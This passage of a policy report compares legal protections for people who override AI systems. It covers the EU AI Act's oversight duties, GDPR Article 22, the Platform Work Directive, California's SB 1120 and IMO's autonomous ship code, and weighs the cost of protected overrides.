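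The ranking would change if it measured how much each protection could help the master in the Pacific example. A load line and a port inspector would not keep the ship off a northern route through a storm, and a court award would come years later. An owner who had asked for the extra day before signing the charter would help most, but the evidence that owners do this is among the weakest in the table.

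## Legal protection for people who override AI systems

Most protections for a ship's master are older than routing software. Newer laws on automated decisions also give people in other jobs the power to overrule a program, but almost none cover what happens to someone who uses that power.

### The AI Act's overseers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring workers, scoring borrowers and granting public benefits. The system's developer, called the provider, must design it for human oversight. *Article 14*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or stop the system.

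The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own resources. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision, limits targets for agreeing with the software, or forbids the deployer from punishing an overseer who overrides the software. A court might decide that someone who fears dismissal lacks real "authority" or "support", but this isn't explicit in the text.

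Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. John Loftus won his case against Horizon Lines on similar grounds, because he had reported faults to the authorities. An overseer who rejects 50 of an AI system's recommendations but reports nothing would have a weaker claim.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the Act's rule on over-reliance, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A provider can warn users about the risk, but only the deployer can give them more time or drop a target for how often they agree with the system.

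Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both people are gates in Baum and Laux's terms, like the captain and dispatcher who sign an American flight release. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border control if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

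None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain safety laws. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act should take full effect in 2028.

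Even then, older systems are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. In 2029, an employer could still be using a hiring program from early 2027 without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030.

### A program that scores the master

The Act probably doesn't treat ordinary routing advice as high-risk. The infrastructure entry in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and digital infrastructure, but not shipping. Marine equipment appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, in a section to which Articles 14 and 26 don't directly apply. Under the 2026 regulation, software used solely for performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A bad route could do that, but shipping software would still have to fit one of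 the Act's high-risk categories.

Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, which would include a program that evaluates the master. Two examples from the European Commission show fairly clearly which programs count as high-risk. A scheduling program is high-risk if it gives workers lower priority for shifts when they decline certain offers. A delivery platform's program that suggests busy areas to couriers is not high-risk, because couriers can ignore the suggestions without a penalty or any effect on future work, and the platform keeps no register of who refused.

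A shipping company covered by the Act might use software to score masters on how often they follow recommended routes, and consult the scores when it offers contracts. This system looks much closer to the scheduling program than to the courier suggestions. The company would have to tell masters about it and assign someone to oversee it. But the overseer would be a person in the office who can correct a master's score. The master would benefit only if that person understood why the master had taken the ship south instead of following the recommended route, and was willing to explain it.

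Calling the program advisory would not settle whether it is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, says that under the Commission's draft guidance, human involvement alone does not take a tool out of the high-risk class. One of the Commission's examples is a ride-hailing platform where the algorithm in practice sets drivers' pay despite formal human oversight. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. Separate guidance on how to meet the oversight duties is to follow.

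### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

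This right belongs to the person the decision affects, such as a loan applicant, and the employee who reviews the application gets no new right. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the decision process, but they interpret Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a person who is prepared and able to correct the system.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, meaningful human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who clicks "approve" on every case would not meet that standard. But the guidelines don't specify how long a review should take or what the company may do to a reviewer who changes too many decisions.

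In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The lender's employee may have had formal authority to approve the loan, but the court focused on something closer to what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a wider package. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the GDPR changes after the AI Act amendments had become law.

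### Protection from dismissal for platform staff

The strongest protection is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies, such as ride-hailing and food delivery platforms, that use automated systems to organise people's work. Under Article 10, a platform must have enough staff to oversee the effects of automated decisions on its workers. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to do this job, "including for overriding automated decisions". They are protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing it.

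The last phrase resembles the one in IMO's 1979 resolution on masters, but governments must put the Directive's version into national law. The phrase could plausibly cover a withheld bonus or a platform's decision not to renew a contract. It might therefore limit targets indirectly, since a platform that cut overseers' pay for overriding too often would be treating them adversely. The Directive does not address targets with no penalty attached.

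Other rules in the Directive affect how much work overseers have. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision from a contact person who has the authority to discuss it. They can also request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The deadline sets no minimum time for each review, so an overworked reviewer could meet it by spending two minutes on each case.

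The protection has two gaps. First, the contact person needs competence, training and authority, but the article that creates this role doesn't repeat the protection from dismissal. Second, the Directive makes retaliation easier to prove for platform workers but not for the platform's own oversight staff, although national law may. If a worker establishes facts that suggest they were dismissed for using the Directive's rights, the platform has to prove another reason. Loftus benefited greatly from a similar rule.

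The law firm Ogletree Deakins also considers the Directive more demanding than the AI Act, partly because platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years. But the Directive's scope is much narrower. An ordinary shipping company is not a labour platform, so its masters could not rely on the Directive.

### A clinician's decision in California

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, bars AI used by health insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must determine medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients.

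The clinician has strong formal power because the insurer cannot lawfully refuse care on these grounds until a clinician has decided. California sets maximum times for insurers to decide, which help a waiting patient but may hurry the clinician. SB 1120 does not protect a clinician whose employer resents too many approvals.

A law like this would address only part of the dispute over nH Predict. It would require a doctor to make the final decision, but the reported target applied to the coordinators who decided when a case reached the doctor. Federal law also mostly overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage, the type of plan in that lawsuit.

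### The master of an autonomous ship

IMO has been writing a code for autonomous ships, including those controlled from shore. Its 2025 timetable called for a voluntary version in May 2026, then a period of gathering experience. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and begin to bind shipping companies in January 2032.

During the drafting, an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its level of automation. The master does not always have to be aboard, but must have the means to intervene when necessary. One master might be responsible for several ships at once, under conditions still to be settled.

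Having one master ashore oversee several ships would preserve the master's causal power, but could reduce the time and information available for each ship. A master overseeing four ships has an average of 15 minutes an hour for each and cannot feel how any of them is rolling. Storms tend to affect neighbouring ships together, so all four might need attention in the same hour. But a master ashore may have slept better and would have colleagues nearby. SOLAS regulation V/34-1 would presumably still forbid others to interfere, but would protect a remote master's job no better than any other master's.

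### The rules compared

| Rule | Right to override | Competence | Time | Information | Protection from reprisal | Limits on targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for assigned overseers | Required, with training | "Necessary support", but no minimum | Overseers must be able to understand the system and its output | Only for reporting breaches, under Article 87 | None |
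| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority to change the decision, under regulators' guidelines | Required by the guidelines | No minimum | All relevant data, under the guidelines | None | None |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Yes, for oversight staff | Required, with training | Enough staff, but no minimum per case | Not specified for overseers | Yes, from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment | None directly |
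| California's SB 1120 | Only a clinician may decide against care | Licensed and competent in the clinical issue | No minimum | Treating provider's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | None | None |
| Agreed principles for IMO's autonomous ships code | Master must have the means to intervene | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | None |

The rules are most similar on competence, perhaps because a company can prove competence with a certificate or a training record. Time is harder to regulate, since some cases need an hour and others a minute. But a regulator could require companies to publish how many cases each overseer handles in a day, which would expose the worst workloads without setting a minimum time for every case.

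### Enforcement so far

Only the GDPR has been in force long enough to produce informative rulings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly over its automated decisions about riders.

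These cases show that authorities sometimes check a company's claim that a human made the decision. But both cases protected drivers and riders, and neither involved a reviewer whose employer had punished them for disagreeing with the software.

The deadline for putting the Platform Work Directive into national law was 2 December 2026, so its protection for overseers has no track record. The European Commission must review the Directive by December 2029. The platforms' own evaluations should come sooner, and could be useful if they include how many decisions overseers changed and what happened to those overseers. There seems to be no published evaluation of whether California's law has changed clinicians' decisions. The AI Act's oversight duties have not started, and the autonomous ships code is not mandatory. These four sets of rules are evidence of what their drafters intended, but nobody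 has yet shown that they make people freer to override a system.

### Cost and worse decisions

Employers object that such duties cost money. McClune's column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* (2026) argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save a great deal later. Whether it does depends on the kind of decision being reviewed. Suppose a platform reviews 10,000 account suspensions a year and pays reviewers €30 an hour. The reviews cost €75,000 at 15 minutes each and €10,000 at two minutes each. The extra €65,000 is a good investment if careful review prevents many wrongful suspensions, but a waste if the software is almost always right or the reviewers can't spot its mistakes.

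A more serious objection is that protected employees may replace good recommendations with bad decisions. The car parts retailer's buyers reduced profits on average when they overruled the program, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a speaker who complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. If employers can't discipline anyone for overriding a system, they may have to keep employees who override it out of habit or dislike.

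Lawmakers could protect only good-faith decisions about safety. This would cover a master who turned south to avoid a forecast storm, but not a buyer who ordered too many brake pads. The case for protection is stronger where one missed danger can do far more harm than many unnecessary overrides.

Suppose a job guarantee leads masters to make 100 extra detours a year, at $36,500 each, and 90 of them avoid no real danger. If each of the other ten avoids a 1 in 200 chance of a $100 million accident, the detours cost $3.65 million and prevent an average loss of $5 million, so the guarantee is worth having even though masters are wrong about nine in ten of the extra detours. If the risk is only 1 in 500, the average loss prevented falls to $2 million and the guarantee costs more than it saves.

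In some jobs, the law should also protect overrides made for reasons other than safety. A platform overseer who reverses an unfair suspension protects a worker's income, and the Directive rightly covers that. It protects overseers whenever they "exercise their functions" and doesn't mention good faith, so national courts may have to decide whether it covers someone who reverses every decision without reading it.

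Good faith is also hard to prove. In the Kanmon Strait arbitration, the owners first asked for a different route so that they could change crew, and later raised safety. Other people could use the same excuse. A short note written at the time of the decision would help to distinguish real concerns from those invented later, but an exhausted master who writes it badly shouldn't lose all protection.

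The employer would still need a way to remove a master with consistently poor judgement. It could ask independent mariners to review a sample of the master's decisions, using only the forecasts available at the time. The sample should include recommendations the master followed as well as those he or she rejected, because a master who accepts every dangerous route also has poor judgement.
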